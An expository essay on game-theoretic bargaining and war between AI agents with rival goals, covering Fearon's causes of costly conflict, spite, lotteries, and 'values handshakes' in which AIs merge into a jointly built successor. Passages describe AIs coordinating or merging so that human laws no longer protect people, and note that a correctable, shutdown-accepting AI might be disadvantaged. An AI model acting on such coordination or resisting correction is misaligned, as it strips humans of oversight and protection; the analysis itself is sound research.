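# Fighting or bargaining between AI agents with rival goals, and when a third agent would keep the peace

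## The question and the ideas it needs

AI safety researchers who work on conflict between AI agents study what two or more agents will do when their goals cannot all be met. Most of the theory predates these agents. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, developed the mathematics, and political scientists applied it to wars between states.

The basic case has two agents, A and B. A wants to run as many computations as it can, and B wants to build as many greenhouses as it can. Both need the same matter and energy, but neither wishes the other harm. A third agent, C, has no claim on these resources but will have to live beside whichever agent gets them.

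Suppose the stock is 100 units, and a war destroys 20 of them and leaves A with 50 and B with 30. If A and B had instead split the whole stock 60 to 40, each would have ten more units. Whatever the result of the war, both would have more if they had agreed to the same shares without fighting and divided the units that the war destroyed. Capable agents can see this before they start. Why would they ever fight? And if they might, when would C gain by stopping them?

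### Goals, utilities and equilibria

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. B's terminal goal is greenhouses, and it wants steel only because greenhouses need it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* relies on an argument from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, that nearly any goal becomes easier to reach with more power, autonomy and resources. Agents with unrelated terminal goals can therefore want the same things and come into conflict, even if they have nothing against each other.

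Utility is a number that records how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. Suppose B values each unit of the stock at one point and has a 60% chance of winning a war that leaves the winner 80 units and the loser none. War is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 points to B, so B prefers a sure 50 units. In most of the theory, calling an agent "rational" means only that it picks the option with the highest expected utility.

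A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Drivers who all keep to the right are in a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switches sides alone will crash.

An outcome is efficient when no other available outcome is better for everyone. An efficient outcome need not be fair. Giving all 100 units to A is efficient, for example, because any other division gives A less.

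An equilibrium can be inefficient. Suppose A and B each decide whether to build weapons. If neither does, each gets 3 points. If both do, each gets 1. If only one does, the armed agent gets 4 and the other gets 0. A scores higher by arming whether B arms (1 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3), and the same holds for B. So both arm and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if neither had armed. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

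*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines a costly, or inefficient, conflict as one in which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one they got. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) If a war leaves A with 80 units and B with none, the conflict was costly even though A won, because both would have preferred a peaceful split of 90 to 10. The surplus is what the parties together save by settling, here 20 units. The definition counts only costs to the disputants, so a war between two AI agents could ruin every human bystander and still not be costly in this sense, if one of the agents preferred it to any settlement the other would accept.

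### Rival goals and opposed goals

When A and B divide a fixed stock, every unit A gains is a unit B loses, so they disagree about every division. But war could burn the stock, which neither wants, so the possibility of war gives them a shared interest. Agents with rival goals like these compete for resources, but there are still outcomes that both would rather avoid.

Agents with exactly opposed goals have nothing to bargain over. Suppose an agent D wants as few greenhouses in the world as possible. D would welcome a war that destroyed a fifth of B's steel. Whatever is better for B is worse for D, so no outcome can improve on another for both of them. Every outcome, including war, is therefore efficient.

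Clifton and colleagues call D's attitude pure spite and think it quite unlikely in its extreme form. They also describe an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept any settlement but its favourite. They worry more about milder versions. An agent with a little spite gets some satisfaction from the damage it does, which offsets part of its losses from the war and shrinks the bargaining range, the set of settlements that every party prefers to a fight. They suggest that training could produce such agents by accident, because if developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can advance by giving up some of its own score to lower someone else's.

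The puzzle also barely applies when one side is vastly stronger, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting and so would save almost nothing by settling. Models of strategic conflict don't apply to a person stepping on an anthill, for example. For this reason, Goldstein, who writes about war between AI systems and humanity, restricts the argument to systems of roughly human-level power.

### Strikes, lawsuits and wars

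Economists first met the problem in labour disputes. During a strike, workers lose wages and the firm loses output, yet the two sides eventually sign a contract they could have signed at the start. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan on why this is hard to explain. If a theory could predict when a strike would happen and how it would end, the union and the employer could use it to agree to the same terms without a strike.

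The paradox is named after John Hicks, who thought that most strikes came from faulty negotiation. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) traces the explanations that followed. Some researchers still attributed strikes to mistakes, but argued that the two sides make fewer of them when mistakes would do more harm, because they then write procedures in advance for the most damaging disputes. In the 1980s researchers turned to rational explanations, chiefly that a firm knows more about its own profits than the union does.

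Lawsuits have the same structure. Hubbard (2018), in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, compares a legal claim with a territorial one. In each, both parties know the stakes, the costs and the odds, and the conventional view is that they will surely settle. Hubbard, a law professor, sees both as a single "puzzle of conflict" and finds it odd that scholars of war, litigation and strikes have mostly worked on it separately.

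The usual starting point for explaining war is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon, a political scientist, set aside wars that come from leaders' irrationality and wars whose leaders collect the benefits while others suffer the losses. He focused on the hard case of a unified, rational state that weighs the losses and fights anyway. His main complaint was that the popular explanations did not address this case. Some scholars pointed out that no world government exists to stop states from using force, but this does not explain why a state would choose war when a less destructive option is open to it. Others said that each side expected to gain more from war than it would lose, but this does not explain why the two sides did not agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses. Fearon argues that a real explanation has to identify what prevents such a bargain.

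Later writers on AI adopted this demand. Goldstein applies it to humans facing AI systems, and Clifton and colleagues apply it to AI systems facing one another. An AI agent has no soldiers to lose and may have no electorate, but it does have resources to lose, which is enough for the puzzle to arise.

### What can prevent the bargain

Clifton and colleagues name three causes of costly conflict between rational agents:

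- **Private information:** an agent knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that its rival does not, and has a reason to keep it hidden, so the rival may gamble on a demand that turns out to mean war.
- **Commitment problems:** a settlement that everyone prefers to a fight fails because some party would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to.
- **Miscoordination:** peaceful outcomes are within reach, but the agents choose without knowing each other's choices and the choices do not fit together, as when each makes a binding demand and the demands add up to more than the whole stock.

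They believe the list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases, and they argue for this informally. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers agents that have no secrets from each other, can make binding promises of the form "I will if you will", and can settle matters by a joint lottery. It shows that any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone can be reached in some equilibrium. So if every equilibrium of a game is wasteful, one of these conditions must have failed. Either the agents have secrets, or they cannot bind themselves, or they are fighting over something they can neither divide nor allocate by lottery.

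The remaining possibility is that a good equilibrium exists but the agents fail to reach it. They may settle into a worse one or reach no equilibrium at all. For example, two drivers speeding toward each other can each reasonably judge that the other will probably swerve, but being rational doesn't guarantee that either guess is right.

Fearon's list is slightly different. Its third entry is indivisibility, where the parties cannot share the prize, such as the throne of Spain. Fearon did not put much weight on it, since states can usually pay each other, trade across issues, take turns or draw lots. Clifton and colleagues move it to an appendix. The real difference between the lists is over miscoordination, which Fearon gave even less weight. He thought it far-fetched that two states able to talk to each other would fail to overcome a problem that was only one of coordination. Whether that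 holds for AI agents depends on whether they talk before they bind themselves.

Hubbard's lawsuits are a useful test of the three causes. They look like a commitment problem, though at first they seem to fit none of the three. American federal courts receive thousands of suits each year over unpaid debts whose existence and amount nobody disputes, so no secret explains the filings. Hubbard attributes them to stalling. Before a suit exists, a debtor can do well by negotiating without ever agreeing, so the creditor pays to file and the two settle afterwards. If the debtor could commit to not stalling, the creditor would have no reason to file.

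### How loosely existing systems fit

All of this assumes an idealised agent with one fixed goal and consistent utilities. Fearon defended this assumption for states without claiming that real leaders are rational. He argued that nobody can say how much of a war to blame on irrationality without first working out what rational parties would have done. For AI, if ideal agents would sometimes fight, then greater capability will not bring peace by itself, but even if they would always settle, we still wouldn't know whether a real system would.

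Existing AI systems only partly match the ideal, and come closest in simple choices under uncertainty. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered language models either a sure number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, to find the sure amount that a model valued the same as the gamble. For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, close to the gamble's expected value of 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went against the trend by being more cautious, and its answers varied far more from run to run than those of three other frontier models. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable one, but the figures in its table indicate the opposite.) Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

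*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) covers problems in which a model must act without knowing which of two states the world is in. For the most capable models, a single hidden variable could reconstruct behaviour across 16 different prompts with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that these models have consistent beliefs, though only in a world with two possible states.

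The assumption that AI agents have goals is less secure. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, both prompts promised the same outcome, but one also urged the model to do well. Judges preferred the work from that prompt 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work for the outcomes they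 favoured. The seven did not include the leading laboratories' strongest models, but a model that ranks one outcome above another and does not write a better essay for it is still some way from being an agent that would fight for it.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent, meaning that the model went wrong differently on each attempt. This is a further difficulty, because an agent with a fixed wrong goal should mostly go wrong the same way each time. The frontier models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

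*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some evidence of that. Recent agents running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their assigned goal of maximising profit under pressure to abandon it. But when the experimenters gave them the context from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. Their goal came from their instructions, as it does for most agents now in use.

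## Two agents dividing one resource

Suppose A and B are consistent agents with fixed goals, as the theory assumes, and both want the same prize. Fearon's model of war shows which divisions of the prize both would prefer to a fight.

### The bargaining range

Let the whole prize be worth 1 to each agent, and let A win a war with probability p. The winner takes everything. Whoever wins, A loses a and B loses b from fighting, both measured as shares of the prize. A's expected utility from war is then p − a, and B's is (1 − p) − b.

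Let x be the share that a peaceful settlement gives A, which leaves 1 − x for B. A prefers the settlement to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is less than p + b. Both agents therefore prefer the settlement when x is between p − a and p + b. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width equals the surplus, a + b, unless part of it falls below 0 or above 1. If a + b is greater than zero, the range is not empty.

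If the prize is 100 units, A's chance of winning is p = 0.6, and each agent loses 10 units by fighting, then A expects 60 − 10 = 50 units from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore accepts any split that gives it at least 50 units, and B accepts any split that gives A at most 70. The two expectations add up to 80 units, so peace saves 20. A 60–40 split gives each agent 10 units more than it expects from war.

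Whether an agent is willing to fight depends on the size of the costs relative to the stakes. Suppose the odds and costs of war stay the same, but the prize is only 20 units. A now expects 12 − 10 = 2 units from fighting and B expects 8 − 10 = −2, so B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight for it. The economist Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, reaches a similar result with a model in which only the loser bears the extra cost of war. Skaperdas thinks the severe cost of a nuclear war has helped to prevent one.

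Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The agents recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They can divide the prize as finely as they like. Neither agent is risk-seeking, so neither prefers a gamble to a sure share equal to the gamble's average payoff.

Risk aversion makes settlement easier. Suppose each agent values a share of the prize at the square root of that share, so each additional unit matters less than the one before. An even chance of winning the whole prize is then worth 0.5 to each agent, the same as a guaranteed quarter of it (√0.25 = 0.5). Both agents would prefer any split between 25–75 and 75–25 to an evenly matched war, even if the war destroyed nothing.

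### Conceding what matters least

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes another source of gain that does not depend on the damage done by war. In its example, two evenly matched movements race to build the first AGI, and the winner will control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race.

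But the ecologists may care more about species variety and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every species. They could also add robot animals, or simulated ones that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this arrangement at about 60, better than an expected 50.

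On a graph with the welfarists' score on one axis and the ecologists' on the other, races with different odds lie on a straight line between total victory for one side and total victory for the other. The best compromises lie on a curve that bulges beyond that line. Economists call this curve a concave frontier. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists score 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists score w. The ecologists lose only 1 point as the welfarists gain their first 10, but 19 as the welfarists gain their last 10, because the ecologists start by giving up what they value least. The two sides' scores are equal at about 62.

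A and B have less to gain in this way if every unit of the stock is equally useful to both. Tomasik notes that when two goals exclude each other completely and neither agent minds risk, compromise itself brings no gain. An agent that wants only paperclips is indifferent between a sure two-thirds of all resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything, so it would settle only to avoid the damage of a fight.

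But real resources differ in kind, and agents may value them differently. Suppose the stock consists of 50 units of energy and 50 of metal. A, which runs computations, gets 1.5 points from each unit of energy and 0.5 from each unit of metal. B, which builds greenhouses, gets 0.5 from each unit of energy and 1.5 from each unit of metal. If each takes half of everything, each scores 50, which is also what it would expect from an evenly matched war that destroyed nothing. If A takes all the energy and B takes all the metal, each scores 75.

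Sometimes the same resources can serve both goals. Tomasik imagines a staple with room for paperclips inside it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which is about people's moral views in a technologically advanced future, calls such things hybrid goods, but gives reason to doubt that they would often help. If two people each want as much as possible of something very specific, a mixture will probably serve neither well. People with similar views can even have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones. Two people who each want everyone to worship a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. By the same reasoning, two agents that want paperclips of different colours compete for the same iron, and may have less to trade than A and B.

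People often miss gains like these. Tomasik cites the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that charities on opposite sides of gun control redirect the spending that would cancel out to a cause both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this. One possible reason is that each side overrates what it achieves per dollar. Another is that the less effective side would have to admit it was less effective by accepting an unequal rate of exchange.

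Existing AI models can find good trades, at least when nobody pushes back. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) had models try to split resources with a teammate in the way that was worth most to both sides combined. In one task, two groups shared food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points. When the other group's leader threatened to walk away, Opus accepted that leader's 37-point split.

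Frontier models found the best split in 100% of runs when one model could see both sides' needs, and in 84% with an ordinary teammate. When the teammate pressured them, used guilt and threatened to leave, they met all the criteria for success in only 14%. These models were trying to help both sides, so the test is weak evidence about agents with rival goals. But it suggests that existing models may lose value in bargaining by giving way too easily, which is the opposite of the failure studied in the theory of war.

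### The argument that only one agent can survive

Some writers on AI risk think that single-minded agents could never share. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser each want all the matter in the universe, so each is a mortal threat to the other. The same is true of two versions of one program if an update changed the colour of the paperclips it wants to make. New AI systems will keep appearing, and each adds a rival. On this view, an agent that waits too long will lose, and only one goal can win in the end.

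Critics of the argument reply that an agent can want everything and still settle for less. A maximiser that values every paperclip equally would rather have 60% of the matter for certain than a 50% chance of all of it. This is the risk-neutral agent of Fearon's model, and it has a bargaining range like any other. Some critics add that the two agents could merge their goals and make paperclips in an agreed mixture of colours.

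Other commentators object that each agent would keep scheming for the other's share after any deal. They point out that two superpowers cannot guarantee world peace simply by signing a contract, and see no reason why two AI agents could. This is a better argument because it assumes only that nothing would hold the agents to a settlement, which is a commitment problem and can arise even when the bargaining range is not empty.

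In one illustration of the danger, each agent gets 50 points if both wait. If one strikes first, it gets 51 and its victim gets 10. If both strike, each gets 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like deciding whether to build weapons, so both strike and get 20.

But this result depends on a small difference in payoffs. If a surprise attack on a waiting agent brought 49 points instead of 51, an agent that expected its rival to wait would do best to wait too, and peace would be an equilibrium. Even agents with only one goal each can accept a division if surprise attacks gain them little, or if they can bind themselves not to attack.

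### Preferences that shrink the range

Spite is more dangerous than single-mindedness because it changes which settlements an agent will accept. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants, as an end in itself, to frustrate what other agents want. A spiteful agent minds the losses of war less, and it finds victory more rewarding because its rival ends up with less.

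In the example with a prize of 100 units, p = 0.6 and costs of 10 each, suppose A gains a point for every unit it holds and loses half a point for every unit B holds. War leaves A with 50 units and B with 30 on average, which is worth 50 − 15 = 35 points to A. A peaceful 50–50 split is now worth only 50 − 25 = 25 points, so A will refuse it. A's minimum rises from 50 units to about 57. If B is equally spiteful, the most that B will leave A falls from 70 units to about 63, and the range of splits that both accept shrinks from 20 units to fewer than 7. If each agent dislikes its rival's units as much as it values its own, the range shrinks to zero.

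A higher minimum can also benefit A, however, because a rival that knows about A's spite and wants to avoid a war has to offer A more. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour spite for this reason, since a spiteful agent is in effect committed to fighting unless it gets a good offer. An AI might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. Both ideas are conjectures. Macé and colleagues report that a general wish to do others serious harm is rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is very common. An AI that learned from people would therefore be more likely to pick up vengefulness than general malice.

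Some agents might refuse to settle at all. Clifton and colleagues point out that two unforgiving agents with different favourite settlements will fight even though neither chose to make a binding demand. Skaperdas describes a similar effect of hatred. An agent that finds it painful to negotiate with its enemy may commit itself to war in advance, even if it would otherwise have been better off settling.

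Among people, an offer of payment can make a settlement harder to reach. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with Palestinians and Israelis on issues participants considered sacred. Adding material incentives to a proposed compromise increased violent opposition to it, while a symbolic concession by the adversary over one of its own sacred values reduced that opposition. *What Sustains Wars*, drawing on studies of highly committed fighters, similarly warns that business-like negotiation with them would probably fail. These results are a problem for Fearon, who relies on side payments to make nearly any dispute divisible.

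Parties with sacred values may still find deals they can agree on. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated 256 possible deals, and that both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement for everyone, open access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These deals are not quite a bargaining range in Fearon's sense, because they were compared with the status quo rather than with the expected result of a war. An AI agent could also have things it would not give up at any price, but it need not share the human tendency to become more hostile when offered payment.

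The arithmetic changes most for an agent with increasing returns, which values each extra unit more than the one before. Suppose two such agents each value a share of the prize at its square, they are evenly matched, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Half the prize is worth 0.5² = 0.25 to each agent. Victory is worth 0.8² = 0.64, so an even chance of victory is worth 0.32, and both agents would rather fight than split the prize evenly. Each would hold out for about 57% of the prize, because 0.57² is about 0.32. Together they would need about 113%, so no division satisfies both.

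The war still leaves both agents worse off than a lottery that gives each an even chance of the whole undamaged prize, which would be worth 0.5 to each. Without a lottery, they would accept an even split only if the war would destroy more than about 29% of the prize.

One such agent need not cause a war. Suppose A has increasing returns and B values every unit equally. With a prize of 100 units, the same war is worth 40 units to B, so B will let A have up to 60. A will accept no less than about 57. That leaves a bargaining range only about 3 units wide, compared with 20 if both valued every unit equally. Skaperdas makes the related point that one risk-seeking party is not enough for war if the other is sufficiently risk-averse.

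Tomasik, who considers agents like this rare, gives the example of one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. It would therefore gamble on getting all the matter for one enormous brain. Skaperdas doubts that a taste for risk has caused many wars, but thinks increasing returns are at least as plausible a cause as indivisible prizes. A river valley, for example, may produce more under one state with a single irrigation system than if two states divided it.

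A prize that cannot be shared is the extreme case of increasing returns, because half of it is worth nothing. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even then, and treats the difficulty as a commitment problem. Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were mildly risk-averse, which suggests that they do not have increasing returns, though only over small numbers of tokens.

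### Why the division follows power

A division within the bargaining range may not be fair. If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each agent 10 units, an even split gives A exactly what it expects from war, so A barely accepts it. If p rises to 0.8, the range runs from 70 to 90, and A would rather fight than take half. Tomasik describes this as "might makes right". Even if an agent's own goals give everyone equal weight, a compromise will still give more to whoever would do better without it.

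The agents still have to choose a point within the range. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, cites two classic arguments, by the game theorists John Nash and Ariel Rubinstein, for splitting the surplus equally. In the original example, this gives A 60 units. Now suppose that war would cost A only 5 units and B 15, with the odds of winning unchanged. A's minimum rises to 55 and the most that B will concede rises to 75, so an equal split of the surplus gives A 65. A gets 5 more units because it can bear a war more easily. In Rasmusen's own model, the party that is more averse to risk also gets less.

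When the frontier is curved, Nash's rule is to choose the settlement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Tomasik applies it to a race that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. The settlement gives the ecologists about 88 points and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain more from the compromise, 14 points to the ecologists' 8, but still end up far behind.

An agent can also get a larger share by making disagreement worse for its rival. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If Bob gives in, no animal suffers, but he loses resources he would have kept if Alice had never existed. Forethought takes this danger seriously because, on many moral views, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats could destroy much of the value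 of the future.

Dividing a resource by power also gives agents a reason to build up their power before they bargain. In a model by Skaperdas, each side first decides how much to spend on arms, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of the total spending. Suppose the prize is 100 units and a war would destroy 20 of them. If the two sides expect to avoid war and split the 20 units saved equally, each spends 20 units on arms. Each ends up with a net gain of 30 units, compared with 20 if they had armed and fought, but together they have still spent 40 units on arms.

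If both sides expected an even split regardless of strength, neither would spend anything on arms and each would keep 50 units. Skaperdas concludes that norms of fair division can be valuable even among states with no authority above them. But in this model, an agent that armed even slightly against an unarmed rival would be certain to win a war and could take 80 units instead of the 50 the norm allowed. The norm would therefore last only if something else kept the agents from arming or attacking.

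## Settling without a fight: merged goals, lotteries and simulated wars

Two agents can know that a bargaining range exists without knowing how to carry out a settlement, or whether doing so would use fewer resources than the war. Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an openly speculative essay posted on April Fools' Day, gives an example for comparing the options. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet midway between their galaxies.

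Alexander lists four reasons for the paperclip and thumbtack AIs not to fight. Either AI might lose and disappear. Preparing for war uses up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weak afterwards that a third power could conquer it. And a losing superintelligence might destroy what they were fighting over, out of spite or as a strategy, for example by triggering vacuum collapse, a hypothetical process that would destroy the universe. Both AIs might also be able to predict who would win, which would make the war unnecessary.

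Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 units of matter are at stake, the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 50 units to the paperclip AI and 30 to the thumbtack AI.

### Drawing a border

The simplest settlement is to draw a border. The AIs estimate each side's odds of winning a war, divide the matter 60–40 in line with those odds, and withdraw to their own sides. Each gets 10 units more than it expected from fighting. Neither has to change its goals or understand how the other thinks, because each only needs to see that the other stays on its side.

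But both AIs keep their weapons afterwards, so each has to guard the border for as long as the treaty lasts. If that uses up 10 units each, they have saved nothing. Some of the matter on the thumbtack side may also be better suited to paperclips, so the AIs would have to keep trading to get the most out of it.

The border also depends on the forecast of who would win a war. If both AIs were certain that the paperclip AI would win, it would refuse anything less than 90 units, leaving at most 10 for the thumbtack AI. A perfect forecast removes any reason to fight, along with most of the weaker side's bargaining power.

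### Lotteries and simulated wars

The AIs could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war instead of dividing the matter. They would agree on 60–40, use a random process that neither can rig, and give everything to the winner. On average, the paperclip AI would get 60 units and the thumbtack AI 40, the same as they would get from the border. The lottery is more useful than the border when the prize cannot be shared or the agents have increasing returns.

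If the thumbtack AI loses the draw, keeping its word leaves it with nothing, while going to war is still worth 30 units. With a border, each side holds more than it expects to win by fighting, so each has a reason to keep the peace as long as the odds stay the same. A lottery therefore needs much stronger enforcement, such as having both AIs hand over their resources to a neutral machine before the draw.

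A lottery also requires the AIs to agree on the odds. Participants in online discussions of AI bargaining have suggested that the AIs could avoid this by simulating the war, or fighting a real one over 1% of the universe, after binding themselves to accept the result. If the damage shrinks in proportion to the territory, the small war destroys 0.2 units instead of 20. The winner could take everything, so the war would work as a lottery without anyone needing to know the odds. Or the AIs could run the simulation many times and divide the territory according to how often each side wins.

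A simulation needs accurate inputs, so each AI would have to reveal its real weapons and plans, which an AI that relies on surprise may not want to do. A small real war requires less disclosure, but either side could win it by sending its best forces, even if it could not sustain that strength in a larger war. One sceptic suspected that agents that know too little about each other to avoid war may also know too little to agree on an exchange of information. The sceptic proposed testing this with a formal model in which players could agree to reveal information before they bargain, but did not build one.

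### Building a successor together

Alexander prefers what he calls a values handshake, in which the two AIs replace themselves with a single AI that wants both paperclips and thumbtacks, weighted 60–40. This successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, without any trade between rivals. It can also face a third power as a single agent.

Wei Dai, an engineer who writes about AI risk, described this proposal in *trade or merge?* (2008), before it had its current name. Dai compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but they have to make sure that managers and employees serve the merged company and not themselves. Dai argued that AIs could avoid this last problem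 by building the merged agent to have exactly the goals they agreed on. They would have to check it only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

Later discussions broke the process into four steps:

1. The AIs bargain over the design of the successor, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both can watch.
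3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. The original AIs shut down.

The third step is gradual so that neither AI has to take a large risk. If each AI transfers a tenth of its resources at a time and waits for the other to do the same, an AI that cheats can gain only about one instalment before the other stops. Once the AIs have handed over more than half of their resources, the successor is stronger than either of them, so an AI that cheats late would face an opponent that already controls most of the resources. One critic objected that the final step still gives each AI a reason to let the other shut down first. This matters less if neither original has any resources left by then, including hidden ones.

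A simple game shows why agents might hand over control. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent gets 3 points if neither arms and 1 if both do, but does best by arming alone. Suppose a trusted service builds a machine from any program the agents submit, and each agent may let the machine choose for it. Both submit the same program, which arms unless both agents have handed over control. If both hand over control, each gets 3. If only one does, the other faces an armed opponent and gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to hand over control. But the game assumes that the service is honest and that the agents have already agreed on a program, which are the two hardest parts of the real problem.

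Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined goal instead, if a trusted third party checked that they had. Dai noticed that this process might stop with two groups left, because no third party would remain to check the last merger.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai draws two consequences for people. First, AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on the same laws to protect their property. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that such shared laws could let humans live safely among far more capable robots. Second, an AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that lacks this feature, which could put it at a disadvantage against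 AIs that merge freely.

### What the weights do

In its simplest form, the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two original utilities:

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the priority of the first agent's goal. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. If the two agents have the same beliefs, any efficient plan maximises such a sum for some fixed w.

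But a 60–40 weighting doesn't necessarily produce a 60–40 mixture. Suppose each of 100 units of matter can become one paperclip or one thumbtack, and each AI counts only its own product. With w = 0.6, a paperclip adds 0.6 to the successor's score and a thumbtack adds 0.4. The successor therefore turns all 100 units into paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would have done better to fight.

The AIs could repair this in several ways. They could set w to 0.5, which makes every mixture equally good, and write a separate 60–40 instruction into the design. They could draw the weights by lottery, so that the successor has a 60% chance of caring only about paperclips and a 40% chance of caring only about thumbtacks. Or they could give each goal diminishing returns. If the successor values the logarithm of each product, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead it to make 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. Critch (2017),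 in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests a milder version of this last repair, in which the agents adjust their utilities just enough to curve the frontier of possible compromises.

The weights also have to reflect what each agent would get without a deal. In the earlier example, agents A and B share 50 units of energy and 50 of metal. A gets 1.5 points from a unit of energy and 0.5 from a unit of metal, and B gets the reverse. For any w between 0.25 and 0.75, their successor uses all the energy for A's goal and all the metal for B's, and each goal scores 75. If the agents are evenly matched, both prefer this to fighting. But if A has an 80% chance of winning a war that destroys nothing, A expects 80 points from fighting and will refuse the deal.

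To satisfy A, the agents have to raise w to 0.75. At that weight the successor is indifferent about how to use the metal, so they can add an instruction to use some of it for A. With 10 units of metal, A's goal reaches 80 and B's falls to 60. A needs slightly more than that to prefer the deal, and B can give it and still do better than the 20 points it expects from war. The weights alone therefore don't settle the bargain. Critch makes the same point with an extreme example. A machine that serves only one party is perfectly efficient, but the other party would never agree to it.

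The weights also have no meaning until the agents fix the units of utility. If A measured its utility in tenths of a point, all its scores would be ten times as large, and the same w would give A's utility ten times as much influence.

### Agents that expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agents share the same beliefs. Critch found that if the agents disagree about the facts, a successor they build is no longer efficient when it gives each agent's goals a fixed weight.

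In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20 points. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour, to sharing the cake.

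A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake whatever the colour. With a lower weight for Alice it gives everything to Bob, and with a higher one it gives everything to Alice. Critch proved that an efficient robot must instead choose, at each step, the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

P₁ is the probability that the first person originally assigned to what the robot has since observed, and E₁ is the utility that this person would expect from the action after updating on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second person. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Alice had assigned this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so the robot now weights them 90–10 and gives the cake to Alice. If their beliefs had been the same, P₁ and P₂ would have been equal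 and the weights would not have changed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

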